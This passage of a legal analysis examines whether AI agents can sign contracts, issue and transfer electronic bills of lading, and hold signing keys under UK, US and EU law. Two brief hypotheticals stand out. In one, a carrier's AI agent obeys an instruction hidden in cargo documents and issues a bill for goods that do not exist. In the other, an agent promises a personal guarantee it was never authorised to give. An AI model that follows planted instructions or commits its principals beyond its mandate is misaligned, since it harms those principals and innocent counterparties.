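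legalguide.ie's *Written Proof* reprints the reasoning of Judge Pelling, who compared the address to a fax number. He accepted that initials or even a pseudonym could be a signature, but only if someone inserted them to authenticate the document. He considered the address "incidental". He also considered the statute's purpose, which is to protect people from liability for informal messages they may have sent without enough thought.

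Thirteen years later, in *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), the County Court at Manchester accepted an automatic email footer as a signature. Solicitors for neighbours in a right-of-way dispute had agreed by email that one side would buy a small plot with a jetty for £175,000, but the seller tried to back out. A contract for the sale of land needs a signature from or on behalf of each party, and the seller's solicitor had not typed his name. Microsoft Outlook had added it automatically, along with his job title and contact details, as it did to the emails he composed.

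Judge Pearce held that the footer was a signature and ordered the sale to go ahead. Somebody had consciously decided to set up the footer, and the solicitor knew it would appear. He had typed "Many thanks" just above it, which suggested that he was relying on the footer to sign off. The recipient could not tell whether an Outlook rule had added the name or the solicitor had typed it.

Software inserted the mark in all three cases, so automation alone does not determine whether a mark counts as a signature. Somebody chose the footer, with its name and job title, to show who vouches for the message, whereas an email address routes it.

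*Neocleous* gives limited guidance on contracts signed by AI agents. It is a county court decision, so it does not bind other courts. More importantly, the solicitor wrote the email himself and had his client's authority to settle on those terms, so software supplied only the name at the bottom. When the exporter's AI agent concludes a sale, it also writes the message and decides to send it. The agent may well type "Many thanks" too, in which case the phrase is no longer evidence that a human was relying on the footer.

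### Intent formed before the document exists

Suppose that in January the exporter sets up its AI agent to put "Signed for the exporter" and the company's name under every sale it concludes. In May the agent signs a contract for 400 bags. The exporter's staff intended the agent to sign contracts when they set it up, but none of them has seen this one.

UETA's wording favours the signature, because a person may "adopt" a process, and setting up software to sign is a natural example of adopting one. Nobody needs to look at each document, as in the drafters' example of the computer that reorders goods. *Neocleous* also offers some support, since Judge Pearce found it difficult to distinguish a name added under a general rule from a name typed each time. He wanted to avoid disputes about what the sender was privately thinking, and the same concern applies if the sender is a company with an AI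 agent. The buyer sees the exporter's name at the end of a contract, where signatures go.

There are two objections, one of them textual. UETA refers to an intent to sign "the record", and the older definition in the Uniform Commercial Code required a "present intention to authenticate". It is odd to say that someone had a present intention in January to sign a document that did not exist until May. The exporter can answer that, as long as it leaves the agent running, it still intends the agent to sign any sale the agent concludes within its limits.

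The other objection is that the law may require a signature to make people think before they commit themselves. If so, a standing mandate serves that purpose only partly, because the people who gave it considered a kind of commitment and not this particular one. The narrower the mandate, the more they will have considered. If they allowed sales of up to 500 bags at no less than $380 a bag, they have considered nearly everything that matters about a sale of 400 bags at $396. An instruction to "handle our customers" would leave most of the decisions to the software.

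A court would therefore probably treat the exporter as having signed an ordinary sale within the agent's limits. But suppose the buyer worries about delivery, and the AI agent reassures it with an email promising that the exporter's managing director will personally guarantee any refund, with her name at the bottom. The name probably isn't her signature, because she set up the agent to sell the company's coffee and never adopted any process for signing personal guarantees.

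Some promises fall in between: the company might have made them itself but did not set the agent up to make them. The buyer can point to the company's name in the usual place, and the exporter can say that nobody intended the name to authenticate this kind of document. *Neocleous* does not settle this dispute, because the solicitor intended to send exactly the email he sent.

Attributing a message to someone also doesn't settle whether they signed it. Nobody disputed that the email in *Mehta* was sent on Mehta's instructions, so it was his message, but it was still unsigned. A court could likewise attribute an AI agent's email to the exporter and then refuse to enforce it because it lacks a signature.

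### The contract between two AI agents

On 18 June 2026 two American companies announced what they described as a contract signed by AI agents on both sides. ClawBank helps AI agents form companies and open bank accounts, and Shodai turns agreements into programs that track each party's obligations. According to the companies' account, reported by the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, ClawBank's agents negotiated the scope of the work, the price, the deadline and the terms of acceptance. The account says they then signed through a standard e-signature service and linked the signed document to a program on Shodai's system. The deal was for a logo, with one milestone. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, said that it was not scripted and that he gave the agents one goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something."

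Each agent acted for a company formed for it. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an article about the deal, places both companies in Ohio. It describes the software as "the entity itself", with a human involved only in the original filing. Calling the software the entity is legally wrong. Each company signed through its AI agent. If the contract is valid, it binds the two companies, and one of them, not its software, owes the logo.

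It is also hard to remove humans entirely from such a company. A US company that wants a federal tax number must name somebody who controls it, and under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* this must be "a person, not an entity". The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with authority to bind the company must sign the form. ClawBank said in May that another of its agents, Manfred, had formed a company and obtained such a number by itself. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) concludes that the form either named a human or was inaccurate. The blog rentierdigital.xyz reports that Conder signed as guarantor for Manfred's company and would be liable for its debts. That would be a substantial human safeguard, though the two companies in the June deal may have been set up differently.

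The signatures are probably valid. Ohio has enacted UETA, so a company there can adopt a process for signing. Conder's instruction was about as broad as a standing mandate can be, but the experiment was meant to produce some contract, so it is difficult to argue that nobody intended this one. That argument would be stronger for a company that had asked for one thing and received another.

The deal proves little else. Both AI agents belonged to ClawBank and took their goal from the same founder, so nobody had much reason to argue about the price or complain if the logo was late. No court has had to decide whether the contract is enforceable. The e-signature service's checks did not stop software from signing, but this does not settle any legal question. Contracts between machines were already valid in most US states when ClawBank's agents signed theirs.

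For someone dealing with a company like this, the more practical worry is whether it can pay. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees the problem with AI agents' wallets as letting agents move money without becoming legally responsible for it. A company can be legally responsible, but a claim against it is worth no more than the company's assets unless a human has guaranteed payment.

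### Signatures and seals in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature". A natural person is a human being, so a company cannot be a signatory. It can create an electronic seal, which vouches for a document's origin and integrity. The Regulation distinguishes several levels:

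| Instrument | What it needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple signature | Data that a human uses to sign, attached to or associated with other data | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified |
| Advanced signature | A unique link to the signatory, a way to identify them, their sole control, and a way to detect later changes | As for a simple signature |
| Qualified signature | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a qualified certificate | Equivalent to a handwritten signature |
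| Qualified seal | The counterpart for companies, with its own certificate and device | A presumption that the data are intact and come from the stated company |

A typed name at the end of an email can be a simple signature. A qualified signature requires a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to the signatory. A specially supervised company, called a qualified trust service provider, checks the signatory's identity and issues the certificate.

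If the exporter and the buyer were in the EU, their AI agents could seal the coffee contract with the companies' seals. The seals would be good evidence that the text came from those companies and that nobody had changed it. They would not count as signatures, but this would rarely matter for a sale of coffee. The Regulation leaves contracts' validity and form to other laws, and where those laws require no particular form, companies can contract through software without signing anything.

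The definition matters where another law requires a signature. According to signotec's *The eIDAS Regulation and the Digital Signatures Act for businesses* (2026), only a qualified electronic signature can replace written form under the German Civil Code. A company therefore needs a human signatory if it wants to perform an act that requires written form electronically. The German legislator probably chose this rule for security, not to keep AI from signing.

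### Whether an AI agent can use a person's qualified signature

A company might try to get around this by letting its AI agent use an employee's signature. The employee would obtain a qualified certificate, the provider would store the key on its servers, and the agent would send the command to sign.

Some providers already sell most of this arrangement. Evrotrust's *Automated Signing* describes a service that lets a company's systems trigger qualified signatures without anyone clicking on each document. The certificates belong to people who represent the company and can suspend the certificates at any time. Evrotrust's conditions leave much of the legal risk with its customers, who must define who may sign, control which systems can trigger a signature and assess the signature's legal effect. Evrotrust also states that the service is not meant to replace a person where law or practice requires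 someone to review and consent to each document.

sproof's *The KYA Concept* proposes a more cautious design. (KYA stands for "know your agent".) An AI agent would show a bank an electronic power of attorney, and the bank would then send a signature request to the digital identity wallet of the human behind the agent. The transaction would go through only when that human confirmed it. In the terms used here, Evrotrust allows signing under a standing mandate, while sproof wants human approval.

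The legal question is mainly about sole control. An advanced signature, and therefore a qualified one, must use a key that its holder "can, with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control". Defenders of automated signing can stress the word "can" and argue that the condition concerns the signatory's power over the key. Someone who chooses which system may use the key, and can block that use at any moment, arguably has that power. The Regulation's requirements for signing devices fit this reading quite well. A device must not prevent the signatory from seeing a document before signing, but that rule doesn't require the signatory to look at it.

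The stronger argument on the other side is that a signature is data "used by the signatory to sign". If an AI agent decides that a contract should exist, writes it and triggers the key, the signatory has barely used that data. Signing devices must also let signatories protect their keys against use by others. An AI agent is legally a tool and so perhaps not an "other", but the people who run it are. In a large company, they may work in a different department from the employee whose name appears on the contract, so she hardly has sole control of her key.

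The EU amended the Regulation in 2024 and added rules for keys that providers manage remotely. These rules govern who may hold and copy the keys, but don't cover software that gives the command to sign. The corresponding condition for an advanced seal requires the company's control but leaves out the word "sole". This suggests that the legislators meant a signature to be used by only one person, while many employees and machines may use a company's seal.

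Automated signing is easiest to defend when the signatory has approved a batch of finished documents and software only applies the key to each. It is fairly defensible for standard documents made from a fixed template, which seems to be the main use Evrotrust has in mind. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate the terms takes a real risk that a court will find no qualified signature, and the act may then be void if the law requires written form. Using a seal is more honest for such a document because it doesn't imply that a named human signed.

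### Acts that already need a particular human

Some acts require more than a signature from anyone with the right intent. None of these acts occurs in the coffee sale, but they show why lawmakers insisted on a human. Sometimes they wanted someone physically present, sometimes someone who had considered the matter, and sometimes an identified person whom the authorities could hold responsible.

| Act | Main requirement | What the law needs from the human |
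|---|---|---|
| Making a will (England) | The testator intends the signature to give effect to the will, and two witnesses are present | A mind and several bodies |
| Executing a deed (England) | An individual signs in front of a witness, who signs too | Bodies |
| Notarial act (US) | A commissioned official identifies the signer, who appears before them | A body and a responsible official |
| Sworn statement | Someone swears that the contents are true | A mind and a person to punish |
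| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (US) | Two named officers vouch for a company's financial report | Two minds and two people to punish |
| Signature on drug records (US) | The signature belongs to one verified individual | An identified person |

The Wills Act 1837 allows someone else to sign a will for the testator, in the testator's presence and at their direction. But the testator must intend the signature to give effect to the will, and must make or acknowledge it in front of two witnesses who are present at the same time. An AI agent could draft the will but could not supply that intention, so a standing mandate to "keep my will up to date" would fail for lack of both intention and witnesses. UETA excludes wills. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws thought the exclusion had little practical effect, because people seldom make wills as part of a transaction.

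A deed requires nearly as much ceremony as a will, but less thought. The witness watches someone sign and does not need to know what is in the document. In 2019 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, concluded that the witness must be physically present even if the signature is electronic. A company can execute a deed through two authorised signatories, or through one director and a witness. These formalities make forgery harder and give a court somebody to question, but a director can satisfy them without reading the deed. The need for a deed also limits the effect of *Neocleous*. *Emails and Creation of Property Interests* notes that the signature rule in that case covers a contract to sell land, not the transfer itself. The automatic footer could oblige the seller to sell the jetty, but the transfer would normally need a deed.

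Notarization shows that the law can relax a requirement of physical presence and still require a human. Most US states now let the signer appear by live video, but the notary must still be an individual commissioned by the state and must still confirm who the signer is. An AI agent that joined the call in the signer's place would defeat the purpose of the appearance, even if its video were perfect. Convincing fakes also make it riskier to allow appearances by video.

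A sworn statement is different because the law punishes people who lie in one. In US federal proceedings, a signed declaration "under penalty of perjury" can usually replace an affidavit, so the witness doesn't need to appear before an official. But perjury depends on what the witness believed, so they still cannot leave the statement to a program.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, applies the same idea to business. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each periodic report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to twenty years. The Securities and Exchange Commission also prohibits officers from having anyone else sign for them under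 a power of attorney.

An AI agent may prepare the report and check every figure. But if the officer reads only the agent's summary before signing, their statement that they reviewed the report is doubtful, even though the signature is their own. A rule that only barred software from signing would not prevent this.

Drug manufacturers' records are subject to Food and Drug Administration rules known as 21 CFR Part 11. When someone signs a production record electronically, the record must show their name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature belongs to one individual, whose identity the company has verified, and the company may never reassign it. Unless the signature uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Somebody who signs several records in one continuous session needs to enter only one component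 for each signature after the first, but it must be one that only they can use.

These rules allow an employee to approve a whole shift's records one after another, as quickly as they can retype a password, but do not allow an AI agent to hold that password and sign records while the employee is away, even if the agent checks them more carefully than the employee would.

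## Issuing and transferring documents of title

A bill of lading carries a signature, but the signature need not come from a particular human, as it must on a will or a sworn statement. The international rules on bills of lading refer to the carrier, the ship's master or an agent. The main British, American and UN texts on electronic bills refer to a "person", which in legislation normally includes a company. None of these texts requires a human to issue a bill, endorse it, transfer it or surrender it for the goods.

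Bills of lading have two requirements that AI agents complicate. A bill describes how the cargo looked at loading, so a person or a machine has to look at the cargo. An electronic bill must also be set up so that only one person at a time can dispose of it, which is awkward if an outside company runs the AI agent that holds the password.

### Who signs and what the bill states

The master (the ship's captain) or an agent at the loading port almost always signs the bill of lading, according to *An agent's authority to sign bills of lading*, a guide from the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of shipowners' liabilities. The signature binds the carrier if the signer had actual or apparent authority, or if the carrier later ratifies the bill. Banks that pay under letters of credit usually accept a bill signed by the carrier, the master or a named agent for either.

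The Hague-Visby Rules, an international convention with the force of law in Britain under the *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971*, prescribe the contents of the bill. Under article III, the carrier, the master or the carrier's agent must issue a bill if the shipper (here the exporter) demands one. The bill must show the marks that identify the bags, their number or weight, and their "apparent order and condition". The exporter supplies the marks and the number in writing. The carrier may leave out a figure if it reasonably suspects the figure is wrong or had no reasonable means of checking it.

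The exporter does not supply the statement about condition. The Court of Appeal explained why this matters in *The Tai Prize* (2021), a case about soya beans shipped from Brazil to China. The shipper gave the master a draft bill that described the beans as in apparent good order, and the master signed it. Beans in two of the holds arrived charred. According to Hill Dickinson's *Apparent good order and condition of cargo* (2026), the receivers won against the shipowners in China, and the owners recovered half of their loss from the company that had chartered the ship. That company then tried to pass its share on to its own charterer, arguing that the shipper's draft had been wrong.

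The claim failed because a shipper who presents a draft bill is only asking the master to look at the cargo and decide whether the description is right. If the master disagrees, he must add a remark. The beans were already damaged at loading, but a reasonable examination would not have revealed it, so the bill was accurate. The master did not have to stop the loading and wait for the dust to clear.

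In the coffee sale, the exporter's AI agent will probably draft the bill, and the carrier's AI agent will compare the draft with the booking. A match doesn't show what condition the coffee is in, because both describe what the exporter promised to ship. If the carrier's agent signs every draft that matches its booking, it may be vouching for bags that nobody has examined.

### Goods that never went on board

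For more than a century, an English carrier could sometimes avoid liability on a bill of lading that its ship's master had signed. In *Grant v Norway* (1851), a master signed a bill for twelve bales of silk that were never loaded, and the holders of the bill had lent money against the silk. The court held that a master has no authority to sign for goods that are not on board and that everyone in the trade should know this, so the lenders could not recover from the shipowner.

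The decision was unpopular. In a 1991 report, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales pointed out that a master certainly has authority to sign bills in general, and that normally only the master knows whether the goods were loaded. Parliament had tried to fix the problem in 1855 by making the bill conclusive against "the master or other person signing". But the signer had rarely made a contract with anyone, so the holder usually had no claim against them. In *Rasnoimport v Guthrie* (1966), a court got around this by holding a loading broker liable for wrongly implying that it had authority to sign for the missing goods.

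Courts also refused to extend the rule. In *The Saudi Crown* (1986), the shipowners' agents had backdated bills of lading, and the owners argued that nobody had authorised the false dates. The judge said that dating a bill was "a routine clerical task" and within the agents' apparent authority.

Section 4 of the UK *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1992* reversed *Grant v Norway*. If a bill of lading states that goods were loaded, and the master or someone else with the carrier's express, implied or apparent authority signed it, the bill is conclusive evidence of shipment against the carrier. This protects the lawful holder, meaning someone who became the holder in good faith.

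### Twelve wet bags

Suppose a clerk at the loading port records that 12 of the 400 bags are wet. The carrier's AI agent misses the entry and issues a clean bill, meaning one without adverse remarks, that describes all 400 as in apparent good order. If the bill had included the remark "12 bags wet", the bank would probably have refused it, and the exporter would have had a good reason to replace the bags before the ship left. Instead the bank pays $160,000, and the buyer collects the coffee and finds that 12 bags, worth $4,800 at the contract price, are mouldy.

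If English law and the Hague-Visby Rules apply, the buyer can sue the carrier because section 2 of the 1992 Act lets the lawful holder of the bill sue as if it had been a party to the contract of carriage. Once the bill has passed to a third party acting in good faith, Article III bars the carrier from using the loading record to show that the bags were wet before they came aboard. The court must assume that the bags looked dry at loading, and the carrier has to explain how they got wet in its care. Older case law has a similar rule for a holder who paid for the bill relying on its statement about the bags' condition. Section 4 of the Act does not help the buyer here because it concerns shipment, not condition.

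The carrier cannot easily recover the loss from the exporter. Under article III, the exporter guarantees that the marks, number, quantity and weight it supplied are accurate, and must compensate the carrier if they are wrong, but this guarantee does not cover the condition of the goods. Some exporters offer a private indemnity in return for a clean bill. In *Brown Jenkinson v Percy Dalton* (1957), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce such an indemnity for a shipment of orange juice in leaking barrels, because both sides knew that the bill was false.

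The buyer may also sue the exporter under the contract of sale for shipping wet coffee, but it cannot recover the same loss twice. The exporter cannot sue the carrier on the bill, because its rights of suit ended when it transferred the bill. The bank could have sued the carrier while it was the holder, but that right has since passed to the buyer.

Small differences at the loading port decide who ends up paying:

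| What happened | Buyer against carrier | Carrier against exporter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bags were visibly wet, and the bill has no remark | The buyer wins | No guarantee covers condition |
| 12 bags were damp inside and looked dry | The bill was accurate, and the carrier may prove that the damp came first | The carrier has probably lost nothing |
| The exporter supplied the figure 400, and 390 bags went on board | The buyer wins for the missing ten | The exporter must compensate the carrier |
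| No bags went on board | The buyer wins under section 4 | The carrier can sue for deceit if the exporter lied |

The third result applies to an ordinary bill, but carriers often add "weight and quantity unknown". The 1991 report mentions such clauses as one situation where article III may not help the holder.

### What changes when software issues the bill

The buyer with the mouldy coffee is in almost the same position when an AI agent issues the clean bill. The carrier used the software to issue bills, so the bill is the carrier's. Article III covers bills issued by the carrier or its agent, so the result is the same whether the software is legally a tool or an agent.

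Section 4 is slightly awkward to apply to software because it refers to a signature by the master or by another "person" with the carrier's authority, and an AI agent is neither. But if the software is a tool, the carrier itself has signed. To avoid section 4 on this ground, the carrier would have to argue that its own signature binds it less than its broker's, and it is hard to imagine a court agreeing. The reasoning in *Grant v Norway* also does not apply to a tool, because the carrier does not need its own authority to sign for missing goods.

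The carrier may be worse off in one respect with software than with a human master. The UK P&I Club notes that a master generally has no authority to certify the quality or grade of goods, as opposed to their condition. If a master writes "Grade 1 arabica" on the bill, the carrier can usually say that he had no authority to do so. If the carrier's AI agent copies "Grade 1 arabica" from the exporter's draft, and the agent is only a tool, the carrier has made the statement itself and would have to argue that readers should understand the grade as the exporter's description.

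Holders also lose a potential claim when an AI agent signs instead of a human. A human broker who signs for missing goods may be personally liable, as in *Rasnoimport*, which helps the holder if the carrier is insolvent. An AI agent has no assets, and its vendor has not clearly promised the holder anything.

A forged bill of lading does not normally bind the carrier, but a carrier whose master signs because the shipper lied to him is still liable to a good-faith holder. Someone who steals the carrier's password and issues a bill has committed something like forgery. If a dishonest exporter instead hides an instruction in its cargo documents, and the carrier's AI agent obeys it and issues a bill for coffee that does not exist, that looks more like lying to the master. The carrier chose a signatory that outsiders can manipulate, so it seems fair for the carrier to bear the loss before an innocent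 bank does.

The law comes closest to requiring a human when the cargo is examined. The CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, summarises *The Tai Prize* as holding that the statement on condition rests entirely on an examination "by or on behalf of the master", so the master does not have to look in person. It also reports that the High Court judge in the same case had accepted an assessment on the master's behalf by "an appropriate expert". Neither court considered cameras. But if a surveyor can examine the cargo for the master, nothing in the reasoning clearly excludes a camera and a program that recognises wet sacks, provided the result is at least as good as a reasonable human examination.

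Sensors may also detect damage that a visual inspection would miss, such as damp inside a dry-looking bag. That damp is not "apparent" under the old definition used by the arbitrator in *The Tai Prize*, which covers the cargo's condition only "so far as meets the eye, and externally". However, the Court of Appeal also asked what a reasonable examination would reveal to the master in the actual circumstances, and a master with a moisture reading on his screen knows that something is wrong. Carriers could end up with a stricter duty because they bought better equipment.

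None of this would have prevented the mistake about the 12 wet bags. A human examined them and recorded what he saw. The software introduced the mistake when it turned the loading record into a bill, and a person who approved the bill without opening that record would have missed it.

### Exclusive control

Two people in different cities can hold the same computer file at once, unlike a sheet of paper, so an exporter could in principle send the same electronic bill of lading to two banks and borrow against the same coffee twice. The laws on electronic bills mainly try to prevent this.

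UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records sets out what an electronic record has to achieve wherever the law on paper requires something:

- For a signature, a reliable method must identify a person and indicate that person's intention regarding the information in the record.
- For possession, a reliable method must establish one person's exclusive control of the record and identify that person.
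- For an endorsement, the record must include the necessary information in accessible form, with a signature.

A method counts as reliable if it is as reliable as its function requires, judged by factors such as the security of the system, independent audits and industry standards. It also counts as reliable if it has in fact fulfilled its function, so nobody can undo a successful transfer just by showing that the software might have failed. The Model Law does not change the substantive law (UNCITRAL, 2017), so a country that enacts it keeps its own rules on who may issue a bill and what the bill proves.

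The UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* is similar. Under section 2, an electronic document qualifies if a reliable system distinguishes it from copies, protects it against unauthorised alteration, prevents more than one person from controlling it at once, lets anyone able to control it prove that they can, and removes that ability from earlier controllers when the document is transferred. Under section 3, a "person" may possess, endorse and part with possession of such a document, with the same effect as on paper.

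American law has two sets of rules for electronic documents of title. Section 16 of UETA applies to an electronic record only if its issuer expressly agreed that it should be transferable. A person controls the record if the system reliably establishes that it was issued or transferred to them, and that person has a holder's rights without delivery or endorsement. Section 7-106 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers documents of title specifically and prevails over UETA where the two conflict, so section 16 matters mostly for promissory notes.

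The New York State Senate's *Control of Electronic Document of Title* gives the text of section 7-106 before and after a reform that took effect in New York on 3 June 2026. The older test, which is still available, requires a single authoritative copy that names the person in control. Under the new alternative, the system must let that person identify itself "in any way", such as by account number or cryptographic key, and must give that person exclusive power to transfer control and to stop others from changing the named holder.

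The new text also allows the power to stop others to be exclusive even if the system has a protocol "programmed to cause a change, including a transfer or loss of control". A holder can therefore control a bill until the bank receives its money and the bill moves automatically to the buyer. The drafters were presumably thinking of fixed programs, not of an AI agent that decides when to transfer. Still, a document of title can change hands under the New York statute without anyone acting at the time.

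### From issue to surrender on a platform

Carriers issue original electronic bills through platform providers rather than directly, according to the *Adoption Guide* from DCSA, the container lines' standards body. On 22 May, the carrier's AI agent sends the platform the particulars of the 400 bags and an instruction to issue the bill. The platform creates the record, attaches the carrier's signature and places the bill under the exporter's control. The law assumes that the signature indicates a person's intention. That person is the carrier, provided it set up the agent to sign this kind of bill.

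The exporter's AI agent then endorses the bill to the bank. An endorsement on paper goes on the back, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) point out that an electronic document may not have a back. An endorsement is valid wherever it appears. A working paper by UNCITRAL explains that under section 7-501(b) of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a transfer of control takes the place of delivery and, where necessary, endorsement. A rule that reserved "endorsing a bill of lading" for humans would therefore miss most electronic transfers under American law, because they involve no separate endorsement.

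According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a transferee gains possession of a document under English law only if it intends to possess it, so a transfer needs slightly more than a change in a database. A court may need evidence of the transferee's "state of mind". If a bill arrives in a bank's account at night and only the bank's AI agent notices, the bank has no state of mind about that particular bill. But the bank opened the account to receive bills, and that general intention should be enough, much as a company possesses the letters in its letterbox before anyone has read them.

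In American law, the Commercial Code as amended by the D.C. Council defines delivery of an electronic document of title as a "voluntary transfer of control". A transfer that the exporter's AI agent makes within its mandate is voluntary in any sensible sense. If the agent sends the bill to the wrong bank, the dispute will be the same as if a careless clerk had sent it. The exporter will say that it never wanted that transfer, and the recipient will answer that the exporter wanted the agent to make transfers.

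At every step so far, the person these laws assume is involved can be a company. Good faith is less straightforward because it depends on what somebody knew or believed, and both the 1992 Act and the Hague-Visby Rules protect only a good-faith holder.

Finally, the buyer's AI agent surrenders the bill to the carrier and asks for the coffee. This can create debts. Under section 3 of the 1992 Act, a holder who demands delivery takes on the liabilities under the contract of carriage, which may include unpaid freight or demurrage, a charge for delaying the ship. The holder can owe these sums even if it never receives the goods. The Law Commissions defended this rule with the example of a buyer who insists on a particular dock and keeps the ship waiting until the water is deep enough. They thought it not necessarily unreasonable for the buyer to pay for the delay even if the cargo is then destroyed.

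By design, the rule exempts banks that hold a bill only as security and do not try to enforce it. A bank's AI agent could remove that protection with one message. If the buyer pays late and the agent asks the carrier to release the coffee to the bank, the bank may owe the carrier any charges that have built up. Banks therefore have good reason to exclude such requests from the agent's mandate, although no law requires it.

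### A vendor that holds the key

If the exporter's AI agent runs on an outside vendor's servers, and the vendor stores the cryptographic key to the exporter's account on the platform, does the exporter still have exclusive control of its bills?

The question of shared control arises because the vendor is a person and its staff could use the key. The AI agent cannot share control with anyone, because software is not a person. The same question would arise if the exporter gave its password to a freight forwarder.

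Under the UK Act, the bill remains a valid electronic trade document. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology distinguishes between having control and exercising it. Several people may have the key, as long as only one can use it at a time and a transfer ends access for all of them. The department gives the example of a paper bill in a vault to which Alice and Daisy both have the passcode. If Alice takes the bill out and gives it to Bob, both women lose control of it. A platform operator's ability to move documents does not disqualify the system either.

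Either the exporter or the vendor can transfer the exporter's bill, but not both. If the exporter endorses it to the bank at noon, the vendor cannot transfer it again at one o'clock. The Act prevents the bill for the coffee from having two holders, but the wrong person can still choose the holder, because the Act counts a transfer as an exercise of control whether or not the person had a right to make it.

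The Act leaves possession of the bill to the common law, under which it depends on factual control and intention. If the vendor holds the key only to carry out the exporter's instructions, and the exporter can also use the account, the exporter should still count as the possessor. This is less certain if the vendor has the only key. The exporter may then have a right to possess the bill without possessing it in fact, and under the 1992 Act a person must possess the bill to be its holder.

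The articles of UNCITRAL's Model Law require "exclusive control" by "a person" but do not address shared keys, so a court would probably have to reason from the requirement's purpose.

New York's new text is more precise, and catches an arrangement that many software customers would consider normal. The power to stop others from changing the named holder can be exclusive even if the person shares it. But it is not exclusive if the exporter can use it only when the vendor does too, while the vendor can use it without the exporter. That is exactly the situation when only the vendor's system stores the key:

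| Arrangement | UK Act | New York's new test |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter and vendor each have the key, and either can act alone | The bill is valid, and the exporter probably possesses it | The exporter's power is shared but can still be exclusive |
| Only the vendor has the key, and the exporter must go through it | The bill is valid, but the exporter's possession is uncertain | The exporter's power is not exclusive |
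| Each has one of two keys, and a transfer needs both | The two count as one person | The exporter's power can be exclusive, because the vendor cannot act alone |

New York's wording leaves a gap in the first row. The provision on sharing mentions only the power to stop others from changing the named holder, not the power to transfer the bill. Read literally, this means a shared power to transfer might not be exclusive, a distinction with no obvious purpose. A person who has both powers is also presumed to hold them exclusively, so the exporter would start with the advantage in court.

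In the second row, the exporter has two other ways to establish control. One is the older test, which still applies and lets a "designated custodian" maintain the authoritative copy. If that copy names the exporter and nobody can add a new holder without the exporter's consent, the exporter can appoint the vendor as custodian and remain in control.

The exporter may also have control through the vendor, if the vendor has control and acknowledges that it does so on the exporter's behalf. The 2022 amendments to the Code also allow this for other assets, including deposit accounts and electronic money, according to a summary by the Maine Legislature. For bills of lading, the arrangement has disadvantages. The vendor does not have to give the acknowledgement, and giving it creates no duty to the exporter unless the vendor agrees to one or other law imposes one. In the version of the Code that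 the D.C. Council enacted, someone who has control only in this way is also not a holder, so the exporter would control the bill but the vendor would be its holder.

The exporter is at risk if a dishonest employee of its vendor sells the bill. American law can protect someone who buys a negotiable document of title in good faith and in the ordinary course of business, even if the seller stole it. In English law, the buyer of a stolen bill normally gets no better right to the goods than the thief had, though there are exceptions when the seller is someone the owner entrusted with its documents. Exclusive control in the statutory sense therefore does little to protect an exporter that has chosen the wrong vendor.

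The two-key arrangement is the safest of the three. The vendor's AI agent can prepare each transfer and apply one key, and a manager at the exporter applies the other, so neither the agent nor anyone who hacks the vendor can move the bill alone. Both British and New York law allow this without putting the exporter's control in doubt, so a company can use the second key to require a person's approval for each transfer.

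### Adoption and recent reforms

Most bills of lading are still on paper. Global Trade Review's *eBL adoption doubles to 5% but barriers to digitisation remain, DCSA finds* reported that nearly 5% of those in container trade were electronic in the first half of 2024. By mid-2025 the share had reached 11%, according to Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Shipping Industry Pushes Toward Electronic Bills of Lading as Adoption Reaches 11%*. Vos gave about the same figure in a 2026 speech, so either growth has slowed or the figure was from 2025.

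Surveys of companies produce much higher figures. ICC's *Survey shows steady rise of global adoption of electronic Bills of Lading* (2024) reports that 49.2% of firms used electronic bills, up from 33% in 2022. But 41.7% used both electronic and paper bills, and a firm that issues one electronic bill a year counts as a user. Individual platforms are growing quickly. IQAX (2026), a Hong Kong company, announced in May that it had processed more than a million electronic bill transactions, after growing 250% in 18 months. *Accelerating Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest ocean carriers have promised to switch completely by 2030, but calls adoption "stubbornly low".

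New York's reform of section 7-106 is the most relevant recent legislative change, since it addresses both programmed transfers and shared power. Much of the other progress has been contractual. Guy writes that few jurisdictions recognise electronic trade documents as equivalent to paper, and that elsewhere the parties have to reach the same result by agreement. In May 2025, CargoX and edoxOnline carried out the first live transfer between platforms under the DCSA standard. The five-platform framework of June 2026 adds a registry that records which platform controls a bill at any moment. The registry prevents a second copy from circulating on another platform, but it cannot show whether a person, an AI agent or a vendor's employee gave the instruction.

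Insurers strongly influence how carriers issue electronic bills. The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members provide liability insurance for most of the world's ocean trade, approves the systems that carriers use. According to Hill Dickinson, it had approved ten systems by the time the UK Act came into force in 2023. It also approved the legal annex behind the 2026 framework.

Each platform's rulebook also binds its users by contract. A rulebook or an insurance policy could require a named human user, or forbid customers to share credentials with a vendor, even where the statutes do neither. A carrier should therefore check both documents before it lets an AI agent issue bills. If the agent breaks a condition of the insurance policy, the carrier may have to pay the buyer the $4,800 for the 12 wet bags itself.

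## Opening, presenting under and paying a letter of credit

The exporter now has a bill of lading and wants $160,000 for it. Whether the bank owes the money depends mainly on rules that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private body, writes for banks and traders. ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), usually called UCP 600, governs any letter of credit that incorporates it. A bank that expects electronic documents can also incorporate ICC's *eUCP Version 2.1* (2023), a short supplement. In this example, the coffee credit incorporates both.

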